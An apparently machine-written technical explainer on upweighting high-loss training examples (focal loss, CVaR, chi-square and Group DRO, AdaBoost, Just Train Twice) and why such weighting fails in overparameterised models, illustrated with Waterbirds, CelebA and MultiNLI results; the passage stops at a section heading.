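# Upweighting hard training examples for robustness, and why it can fail in overparameterised models

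## Average loss, rare groups and hard examples

Upweighting means making some examples count more than others when training a machine-learning model. Many methods upweight hard examples, meaning those on which the model has high loss or makes mistakes. The usual aim is robustness, which means doing well on small groups of data and in bad cases, not only on average. This tends to work roughly as intended in small models, but it can fail in two different ways in neural networks large enough to fit every training example.

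The loss of an example measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, the answer recorded in the data. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the loss, usually over many passes through the data, called epochs.

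Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples. Upweighting replaces the common factor $1/n$ with a separate number for each example:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad q_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1.$$

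The number $q_i$ is the example weight. Giving one example twice the weight of the others has the same effect on the objective as adding a second copy of it to the dataset.

### How a good average hides a failing group

The standard demonstration uses a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or bamboo and broadleaf forest. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training data, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, so the background alone predicts the label very well. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups. A group is a subset of the data on which researchers measure accuracy separately, here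 one combination of label and background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test accuracy after average-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 93.6% |

The accuracies are from *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), which reports a single training run of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on this dataset. Weighted by each group's share of the training set, they average 97.0%. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears as often on land as on water, the same model scores 85.8%. The model misclassifies more than four in ten waterbirds on land, which neither average reveals. Getting all of them wrong rather than all of them right would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points on data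 with the training mix, so average-loss training gives this group little weight.

Worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, shows the failure. In the original 2019 experiments, training on Waterbirds to minimise average loss gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues used two further datasets that recur throughout this literature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the model has to tell blond hair from dark. Few of the men are blond, so gender works as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but isn't part of the task. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the model has to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences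 often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so negation works as a shortcut. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, is pairs whose second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first. Average-loss training reached 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On MultiNLI, using the language model BERT, it reached 82.5% and 65.7%.

Worst-group accuracy depends on someone having identified the right groups beforehand, and it is often measured on few test cases. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists only 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, so an accuracy of 41% has a standard error of nearly four points. Differences of two or three points between methods on CelebA may well be noise.

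Researchers still use these datasets, though the networks of 2019 are old. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) evaluated their method on all three in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies worst-group accuracy on CelebA to models that handle both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fairly criticises all these benchmarks because each involves a narrow task and a shortcut known in advance. It offers a broader test built around shortcut errors, on which the best of the vision-language models then available scored 37.9%.

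### Models that fit everything

In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% in every group of all three datasets. The model had therefore learned the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and it fails only on new images from that group.

An overparameterised model has enough capacity to fit every training example. It interpolates the data when it has done so, with training loss at or near zero. Many parameter settings interpolate the same data, and they can behave very differently on new examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, describe the kind of solution that training tends to find. The model uses the background to classify the large groups, where the background predicts the label, and memorises the few images where it does not. When the bird is a noisier cue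 than the background, this takes less memorising than learning what a waterbird looks like. A smaller model cannot do this because it lacks the capacity to memorise the exceptions.

Kumar's experiment gives some direct support for this account. After training to convergence, Kumar blurred each training image and recorded whether the model's answer changed. It changed for about 70% of the images in the two small groups, and for 7.3% and 3.5% in the two large ones. Blurring an image should easily change a memorised answer. However, this is one run on one dataset, and blurring destroys the detail of a bird sooner than the colour of a lake, so it would also change the model's answer more often on images that the model classifies by the bird.

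### Four reasons for a high loss

If the neglected images have high loss, upweighting high-loss examples could target them without group labels. *HSFM* (2026) follows this reasoning and uses the highest-loss validation examples in each class as a stand-in for the minority groups. But an example can have high loss for at least four reasons, which call for different treatment.

A training example may be hard because it is rare. If a bird is photographed from an odd angle, or its species appears in only a handful of pictures, the model has few similar examples to learn from. Adding more examples of the same kind would lower the loss, and upweighting the existing ones is a rough substitute.

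A hard example may contradict a shortcut that the model has learned. A photo of an ordinary gull in a bamboo forest would be easy to classify from the bird's features, but its loss is high because the model relies on the bamboo. Upweighting is mostly meant to find such examples. They are usually rare, since the shortcut would not help if they were common, but many rare examples contradict no shortcut.

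The example may also be mislabelled, or its label may be unpredictable from the input. Extra weight then teaches the model nothing useful and does harm, because the model can fit a wrong label only by memorising it. Waterbirds has mislabelled images. Its makers labelled the birds by species, and a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks three land birds, the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, as water species. The likely cause is a text search for "tern", a type of waterbird, which also matches "Eastern" and "Western". The source collection has 200 species, with about 24 training images for each, so these three probably supply around 70 of the 1,113 training images labelled "waterbird". If the test set has a similar proportion, a model that recognised every bird correctly would still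 lose six or seven percentage points of accuracy on waterbirds on land.

*MaskTune* (2022) corrected the mislabelled landbirds and removed images that contained several birds, some of which were already in the background photographs. Average-loss training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, against the 60% published in 2019. Kumar's 57.3% suggests that the older figure still holds for the uncorrected data, so the clean-up probably explains the difference. It is unclear how much each correction contributed, because *MaskTune* made both at once. Faulty data seems to account for a good part of the low worst-group accuracy in this best-known example of shortcut learning.

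The last reason for a high loss is that the model has not yet trained long enough. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds with average loss, accuracy on the worst group's training images was 7.1% if they stopped after one epoch and 100% at convergence, although the images and labels were the same. An example's loss therefore depends on the stage of training as well as the example, and a method that selects high-loss examples at epoch 1 will choose different ones from a method that selects them at epoch 300.

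Loss alone cannot distinguish these cases. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) compared two of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They gave random labels to 20% of the training images and made another 20% atypical, in one version by including each of those images once and the ordinary ones twice. They tracked the probability that the network gave to the recorded label, which carries the same information as the cross-entropy loss. The probabilities for the two sets overlapped from early in training, and the overlap grew until, by the end, the probabilities no longer separated the sets.

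This confusion harms methods that select examples by loss. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, studied Selective Backprop, which speeds up training by picking high-loss examples more often. On clean CIFAR-10, when set to keep a third of the examples, it had a test error of 4.4%, about the same as ordinary training. When half of the images had random labels, its error was 33.7%, against 13.3% for ordinary training. It picked a disproportionate number of the corrupted images. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that methods designed for robustness have the same problem, because a rule that selects high-loss examples picks mislabelled ones along with those that contradict the shortcut.

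More elaborate scores do not remove the difficulty. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, compared 13 published measures of how hard an example is, across more than 14,000 experimental set-ups. Many were good at finding the kind of hard examples that the researchers had planted, but none can be used to tell which kind of hardness a new dataset contains.

Other information partly helps to separate atypical examples from mislabelled ones. In the CIFAR experiments, adding randomly flipped and cropped versions of the images let the network learn the atypical examples, while the randomly labelled ones stayed near the bottom. The history of the loss is also more informative than its current value. *CTRL* (2022) detects label errors by clustering examples' loss curves throughout training, since networks tend to fit wrong labels later than right ones. Most rules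 that turn loss into weight use none of this information. Once the model interpolates, the current loss also becomes less informative, because it is close to zero for every example, whatever made it high earlier.

### Counting the examples that matter

Moving weight towards hard examples has a price even when they are the right ones, because the training objective then rests on fewer examples. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

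$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2},$$

which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With $n$ equal weights it is $n$. When one example holds all the weight it is 1.

Suppose that each of the four Waterbirds groups receives a quarter of the total weight, shared equally among its images. A waterbird on land then has a weight of $1/(4 \times 56) = 1/224$, and a landbird on land has $1/13{,}992$. A group of size $n_g$ adds $n_g \times (1/4n_g)^2 = 1/(16n_g)$ to the sum of squares, so

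$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498}+\frac{1}{184}+\frac{1}{56}+\frac{1}{1057}} \approx 652.$$

The dataset still has 4,795 images, but an average taken with these weights is about as noisy as a plain average over 652 images. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the standard error of a weighted estimate shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. The standard error here is therefore about 2.7 times what equal weights would give. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute nearly three quarters of the sum of squared weights, which is the denominator of the effective sample size.

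A related count is the exponential of the weights' entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *MDRefine* (2024), which describes software for molecular simulation, recommends it as less sensitive when weights differ by orders of magnitude. For the Waterbirds weights it gives about 1,770. Both counts depend only on the weights, so neither can distinguish heavily weighted gulls in a forest from heavily weighted mislabelled meadowlarks. A low count also does not guarantee that the weights affect the finished model.

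The first failure, loss of influence, occurs when models trained with different weights end up the same. This can happen because a model with zero loss on every example also has zero weighted loss, whatever the weights. The second, weight concentration, occurs when nearly all the weight falls on a few examples or one group. The weight often goes to mislabelled or unlearnable examples, whose loss stays high the longest.

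## Rules that turn loss into weight

To compare the main weighting rules, suppose a model has losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 1.00 and 3.00 on five training examples. If the loss is cross-entropy, the model gives the five labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.37 and 0.05. Suppose also that the task has several classes and that, on the fourth example, the model gives every other class a probability below 0.37. It then gets the fourth example right and only the fifth wrong. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.87 and the effective sample size is 5.

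### Cross-entropy already favours hard examples

Equal weights do not give the five examples equal influence on training. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. If $y$ is the label, its probability and the loss are

$$p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \ell = -\ln p = -z_y + \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to the label's score gives

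$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each example pushes its label's score up with a force of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. In the example, the forces are 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.63 and 0.95. The hardest example supplies half of the total and the easiest less than 3%. If these shares were weights, the effective sample size would be 2.7. The shares are only a rough guide to influence, because how a push changes the parameters also depends on the network.

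This built-in preference is often too weak to protect a rare group. A thousand examples whose correct labels get a probability of 0.99 contribute as much total gradient at the logits as ten examples that the model gets completely wrong, so a small group can be outweighed simply because it has few examples. The gradient also goes to zero on every example as the model fits them all.

### AdaBoost

AdaBoost, which dates from 1995, combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. It trains the first model with equal weight on every example, then trains each later model with more weight on the examples the previous model got wrong. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the models.

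Let $\varepsilon$ be the total weight of the examples that the current model gets wrong. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every correctly classified example by

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. With one mistake in five and equal weights, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The four correct examples drop from 0.2 to 0.05 each, while the mistake stays at 0.2. After rescaling, the mistake holds half the weight and the others hold an eighth each, which gives an effective sample size of 3.2.

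The mistakes always end up with half the weight. The correct examples had a total weight of $1-\varepsilon$, and multiplying by $\beta$ reduces it to $\varepsilon$, the same as the mistakes. The old model's accuracy under the new weights is therefore exactly one half, no better than tossing a coin in a two-class task, so the next model has to learn something different.

AdaBoost needs a base model that correctly classifies examples carrying more than half of the total weight, but that still makes some mistakes. If the model makes none on the training data, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are both zero. The update then multiplies every example's weight by zero, so the weights can't be rescaled to sum to one. The model's weight in the vote, $\ln(1/\beta)$, becomes infinite, so the ensemble reduces to that model. A network that interpolates its training data reaches this point in the first round,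 when there are no errors to upweight.

In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) used a gentler rule that multiplies the weight of each mistake by a constant $e^{\eta}$. They found that this worked better than AdaBoost's changing factor. With $\eta = 1$, the mistake in the example would get 40% of the weight. The rule has the same limitation, because when there are no mistakes, every factor is one and the weights don't change.

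### Mining the hardest examples

Hard-example mining ranks the examples by loss and trains only on the top $k$, giving each of them a weight of $1/k$ and the rest a weight of zero. With $k=2$, the examples with losses of 1.00 and 3.00 each get a weight of $1/2$.

The idea comes from object detection, where a training image contains a few objects and many patches of background. In the mid-1990s, researchers training face detectors started with a small set of background patches and added those that set off false alarms. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, built this selection into every training step. Their method computes the loss on about 4,000 candidate regions from two images and trains on only 128 of them. When regions overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest loss, to stop a single difficult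 patch from filling many of the 128 places. With one of their networks, the method scored 2.4 points higher on a standard detection benchmark than choosing regions by hand-set rules.

One argument for hard example mining is that it corrects itself, because the loss on a neglected class rises until its examples are selected. Selecting examples this way is sensible when more training on an example would lower its loss by teaching the model something useful, but it gives no protection against wrong labels.

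This kind of mining compares losses only within the current batch. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) turns it into an objective for the whole dataset by averaging the $k$ largest losses. Setting $k=n$ gives the ordinary average, and $k=1$ gives the maximum loss. In the example, $k=2$ gives an objective of 2.00.

### Focal loss

Mining drops easy examples completely, and focal loss fades them out. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiplied the cross-entropy by a power of the same factor that appears in its gradient:

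$$\text{focal loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p, \qquad \gamma \ge 0.$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is plain cross-entropy. With $\gamma=2$, the value that worked best in the paper's experiments, the loss falls by a factor of 100 on an example with a probability of 0.9, but by at most four on an example with a probability of 0.5 or lower. When the factors are rescaled to sum to one, the hardest example gets 67% of the weight and the second hardest gets 30%, for an effective sample size of 1.9.

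The factor changes as the model changes, so the gradient has an extra term:

$$\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{focal loss}}{\partial z_y}\right| = (1-p)^{\gamma}\left(1-p-\gamma p\ln p\right).$$

When this is included, the two hardest examples supply 99% of the total push on the label scores, compared with 83% under plain cross-entropy.

Focal loss needs no ranking of examples and no group labels, because each example's factor depends only on the probability the model assigns to that example's correct label. A detector that checks about 100,000 locations in each image reached an average precision of 36.0 with focal loss, compared with 32.8 with the best version of hard-example mining that Lin and colleagues tried. They also found that other formulas with a similar shape did about as well.

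These experiments are good evidence that easy examples can dominate training when they vastly outnumber hard ones. They are weaker evidence that focal loss improves robustness to rare groups, since they did not address that problem. Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite of robust losses in statistics, which downweight examples with large errors because they may be outliers.

### The worst case within a limit

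Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not start from a formula for the weights. It starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of allowed weights and trains the model against the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible set of weights, the worst choice puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss. The objective is then the maximum loss, here 3.00, and the effective sample size is 1.

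Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each example's weight at $1/(\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The weights that give the highest loss under this cap go to the hardest examples first, each filled up to the cap until the weight runs out. When $\alpha n$ is a whole number, CVaR is the average of the top $k=\alpha n$ losses, and the effective sample size is $\alpha n$. With $\alpha=0.4$ and five examples, the cap is one half, so the two hardest examples get half the weight each. CVaR is then 2.00, and the effective sample size is 2.

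An equivalent formula is more convenient for training:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{t}\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i - t,\,0)\right\}.$$

The number $t$ is a threshold, and only losses above it affect the model. In the example, any threshold from 0.20 to 1.00 gives the minimum of 2.00.

Chi-square DRO limits the total departure from equal weights rather than each weight separately:

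$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(nq_i-1)^2 \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the chi-square divergence of the weights from equal weights, which some papers define with an extra factor of one half, and $\delta$ is the radius of the set. Multiplying out the square turns the left-hand side into $n\sum_i q_i^2-1$, which equals $n/n_{\text{eff}}-1$. The limit is therefore the same as

$$n_{\text{eff}} \ge \frac{n}{1+\delta}.$$

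In other words, chi-square DRO trains against the worst weights whose effective sample size stays above a floor.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give a closed form for these weights, which holds as long as none of them comes out negative. If $\bar\ell$ is the mean of the losses and $s$ their standard deviation, it becomes, for single examples,

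$$q_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1+\sqrt{\delta}\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right),$$

and the worst-case loss is $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\delta}\,s$. With $\delta=1.5$ the effective sample size in the example is 2, as it was for CVaR, but the hardest example now has 67% of the weight and the next has 23%. The worst-case loss is 2.24. CVaR gives both selected examples the same weight however far apart their losses are, whereas under chi-square DRO the weight grows in proportion to the excess loss. A single extreme loss therefore attracts more of it.

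Neither method needs group labels, but both can limit the loss on an unknown group. If $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the data, spreading all the weight evenly over any one group stays within the CVaR cap. CVaR is then at least as large as the worst group's average loss, so a low CVaR means that loss is low too. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this and a similar bound for chi-square DRO with a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ in the scaling used here.

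These guarantees can be very loose. In Waterbirds the smallest group has 56 of 4,795 images, so CVaR trains on the 56 images with the highest losses, whichever group they come from. The proposed chi-square radius would be about 7,160. Putting all the weight on a single image needs a radius of only 4,794, so the proposed radius would allow any weighting of the images, and the objective would be the maximum loss. A radius of $1/\alpha-1$, about 85, would already allow all the weight to be spread evenly over the images in any one group.

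### Group DRO

Group DRO uses group labels to restrict the weights much further. All examples in a group share the same weight, and only how the weight is divided between groups can change. The worst case is then the highest average loss of any group.

Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually. Let $g_k$ be the total weight of group $k$, $n_k$ its size and $L_k$ its current average loss. In the form given by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, the update is

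$$g_k \leftarrow \frac{g_k\,e^{\eta L_k}}{\sum_j g_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{g_k}{n_k}\ \text{ for each example } i \text{ in group } k.$$

A gradient step then updates the model using the new weights, and the two updates alternate. This procedure is the version of boosting with a constant step size, using groups in place of examples and average losses in place of mistakes.

The update accumulates, because the ratio between two groups' weights depends on the sum of all their past losses. Suppose each of the five examples is its own group, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, and the losses do not change. Starting from equal weights, the hardest group has 25% of the weight after one update, 77% after ten and more than 99% after thirty. Normally the losses do change. Extra weight lowers the hardest group's loss until another group's loss is as high, and the weights can settle where the hardest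 groups have about the same loss.

Giving every example in a group the same weight also limits how far the effective sample size can fall. On Waterbirds, the effective sample size is still 56 even if all the weight moves to waterbirds on land.

When the loss is a convex function of the parameters, as it is for a linear classifier, some choice of group weights kept fixed throughout training gives the Group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues use a two-example case to show that this can fail when the loss is not convex, as in neural networks. In their case, one model has a worst loss of 0.6, but training with any fixed weights leads to a model whose worst loss is 1.0.

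The gap between fixed weights and Group DRO varied in their experiments, where they tuned the regularisation and stopping time for each method. On Waterbirds, fixed weights that gave every group the same total weight reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy, and Group DRO reached 91.4%. On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached 64.8%, slightly worse than average-loss training, and Group DRO reached 77.7%.

### When all the losses shrink

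As a model approaches interpolation, all its losses become small. The last column of the table gives the effective sample size when each of the five losses is 100 times smaller. The Group DRO row is computed with each example as its own group, after ten updates with a step size of 0.1.

| Rule | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Effective sample size | With losses 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
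| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| AdaBoost, one round | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 3.2 | No mistakes left |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 29.7% | 67.0% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4, or top 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Chi-square DRO, δ = 1.5 | 2.1% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 22.8% | 66.6% | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO, ten updates | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 10.4% | 76.7% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
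| Maximum loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying every loss by the same positive number changes neither the CVaR weights nor the chi-square weights at a fixed radius. The CVaR weights depend only on the order of the losses. The chi-square weights depend on each loss's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, and the multiplier cancels in that ratio. Both rules therefore weight losses of 0.01 and 0.03 just as unevenly as losses of 1.00 and 3.00.

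The Group DRO update depends on the scale of the losses. Making the losses 100 times smaller has the same effect as making the step size 100 times smaller, so the weights barely move. If most of the weight had already moved to one group before the losses vanished, it would stay there instead of evening out again. A KL penalty on the weights also leads to exponential weights, which depend on scale too if the penalty has a fixed strength.

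When losses are small, $1-p$ is close to the loss itself, so the focal loss factors with $\gamma=2$ are roughly proportional to the squared losses. The hardest example's share rises from 67% to 89%, but its factor before rescaling is below 0.001 and the other factors are smaller still, so the focal loss is close to zero.

### An objection from classification error

Classification error counts every mistake equally, whether the model was nearly right or badly wrong. Hu and colleagues proved that this undermines DRO over freely chosen example weights, because the worst-case error rises with the average error. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

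The proof for CVaR is short. Let a classifier make mistakes on a fraction $e$ of the $n$ examples, and count each mistake as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0. The worst weights put as much as possible on the $en$ mistakes. Each can hold at most $1/(\alpha n)$, so together they hold $e/\alpha$, or all the weight if that is more than 1. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1,\,\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

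This worst-case error never falls as $e$ rises. It is 1 for every classifier with $e \ge \alpha$, so it cannot distinguish between them. For chi-square DRO, the worst-case error also rises with $e$, as $e+\sqrt{\delta e(1-e)}$, until it reaches 1.

With zero-one loss, CVaR depends only on the number of mistakes, whichever groups they fall in. For example, two classifiers might each get 28 of 4,795 images wrong, on data with the same group proportions as Waterbirds. The first makes all its mistakes on waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and gets half of that group wrong. The second makes all its mistakes on landbirds on land and gets 0.8% of that group wrong. If $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the data, both have a CVaR of exactly one half, even though the second has much better worst-group accuracy.

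Models train on a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy rather than on classification error, and reweighting a surrogate usually does lead to a different model. Hu and colleagues show that this gains less than it seems to, because any point that DRO training can converge to is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss, one that punishes large errors more. With weights proportional to $e^{\ell}$, for example, the weighted gradient is the gradient of $e^{\ell}$. In a two-class task, this turns cross-entropy into the exponential loss that AdaBoost minimises, plus a constant. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers and need not improve accuracy on any particular group.

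Their experiments support this, at least for linear models on eight fairly simple datasets. On all eight, DRO over single examples had a higher average error than average-loss training. Its worst error under shifts in the mix of classes was lower on only two.

Using groups known in advance is a much stronger solution, though someone has to supply them. When all examples in a group must share a weight, the worst-case weights can no longer be concentrated on individual mistakes, so the proof fails. The two bird classifiers then have worst-case errors of 50% and 0.8%. In the same experiments, DRO with classes as groups did better than average-loss training under class shifts on seven of the eight datasets and about equally well on the other. On the "adult" dataset, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

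The objection also does not apply directly to worst-group accuracy. CVaR training cannot achieve a lower CVaR of errors than the most accurate classifier, but it might do better on a hidden group if most high-loss examples belong to that group. This depends on the data, and the theory does not guarantee it.

Zhai and colleagues take another approach in their work on boosting, keeping the weights on single examples but making the classifier random. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at most one of them is wrong on any example. A classifier that picks one of the five at random for each prediction is also 90% accurate on average, but its expected error on any single example is at most 0.2. Its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is therefore 0.2, while a single model with the same accuracy has a CVaR of 1. Zhai and colleagues prove that a random classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic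 one with the same average error.

Comparing against a single model makes randomness look rather better than it should, though, because a majority vote of those five models would be deterministic and right on every example. Random decisions can also be abused. As Zhai and colleagues point out, someone refused a credit card could keep applying until they got a favourable model.

They trained ensembles of 50 or 100 networks on four datasets, including CelebA and CIFAR-10, using the constant-step boosting update to set the example weights. For small $\alpha$, the ensembles had a much lower CVaR on test data than a single network but lost some accuracy on the majority. For large $\alpha$, the method gave almost all of the ensemble's weight to the first network, which was trained in the ordinary way. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the example weights. Choosing at random among networks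 that make different mistakes lowers CVaR even if all of them were trained with equal example weights, and the main experiments do not include such an ensemble for comparison.

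## Using a first model's mistakes to find the neglected groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while weighting individual examples by their loss favours any example with a high loss. As a compromise, several methods train a first model that picks up the shortcut, use its mistakes to guess which examples belong to the neglected groups, and give those examples more weight when training a second model.

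### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the best-known of these methods, usually shortened to JTT. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the average loss for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
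4. Train a second model on the new set, again on the average loss, and discard the first.

In terms of example weights, the second model trains with

$$q_i = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda|E|+n-|E|}\ \text{ for } i \in E, \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{\lambda|E|+n-|E|}\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

and these weights stay fixed until the end.

The first model has to stop early because an overparameterised model eventually fits every training example. The error set is then empty, every weight is $1/n$, and the second round repeats average-loss training. AdaBoost has the same problem with a model that makes no mistakes. Stopping too early doesn't work either, because a model that has learned almost nothing makes mistakes in every group. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side of that range.

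The best settings differed a lot between datasets. On Waterbirds they were $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$, with a strong penalty on large parameters and a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the one chosen for average-loss training. The first model was therefore still far from fitting the whole training set after 60 epochs. On CelebA the best settings were $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$, and on two text datasets they were $T=2$ and $\lambda=6$.

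The two text datasets were MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the model has to classify online comments as toxic or not, and it can use mentions of certain identities, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, as a shortcut. The test measures accuracy on 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the four datasets.

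| Method | Group labels on training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and Group DRO, with a range from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

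### What the first model picked out

These benchmarks have group labels on their training sets, so Liu and colleagues could check which groups the first model's errors came from. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data, so the error set had about 257 images. The ratios published for the other groups imply that roughly 136 of these were waterbirds on water and 69 were landbirds on water, with hardly any landbirds on land.

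About half of the error set therefore came from a group in which the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images are labelled "waterbird". Some of these images may also be landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds. With $\lambda=100$, the error set holds 85% of the weight. The share of the weight on waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to 16%, but the share on all waterbirds rises from 23% to 64%. The effective sample size is about 355, roughly half of what equal group weights would give.

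The rare class is even more prominent in two of the other error sets. On CelebA the error set included 95% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of it, while blond women made up about three quarters. On CivilComments the published figures imply that the error set was 11.3% of the training data, the same as the share of toxic comments, and that it included about 97% of the toxic comments that mention an identity. The first model had apparently labelled nearly every comment non-toxic. If so, JTT amounts to counting each toxic comment six times.

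The three classes in MultiNLI are the same size, so there is no rare class to find. The error set contained about 30% of the training data, and the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, made up 2.2% of the error set. JTT also closed the smallest share of the gap on this dataset.

Two further experiments on Waterbirds support the idea that JTT works by changing the proportions of the groups. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so upweighting this "easy" group was useful. Instead swapping every image in the error set for a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86.0%, so it hardly mattered which images within each group the first model got wrong.

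Keeping the error set fixed mattered. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the second model's mistakes, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 77.1% with updates every 10. CVaR chooses the high-loss examples again at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its chosen examples fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training, probably because upweighting a group lowers its loss and other examples then replace it.

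### Learning from Failure

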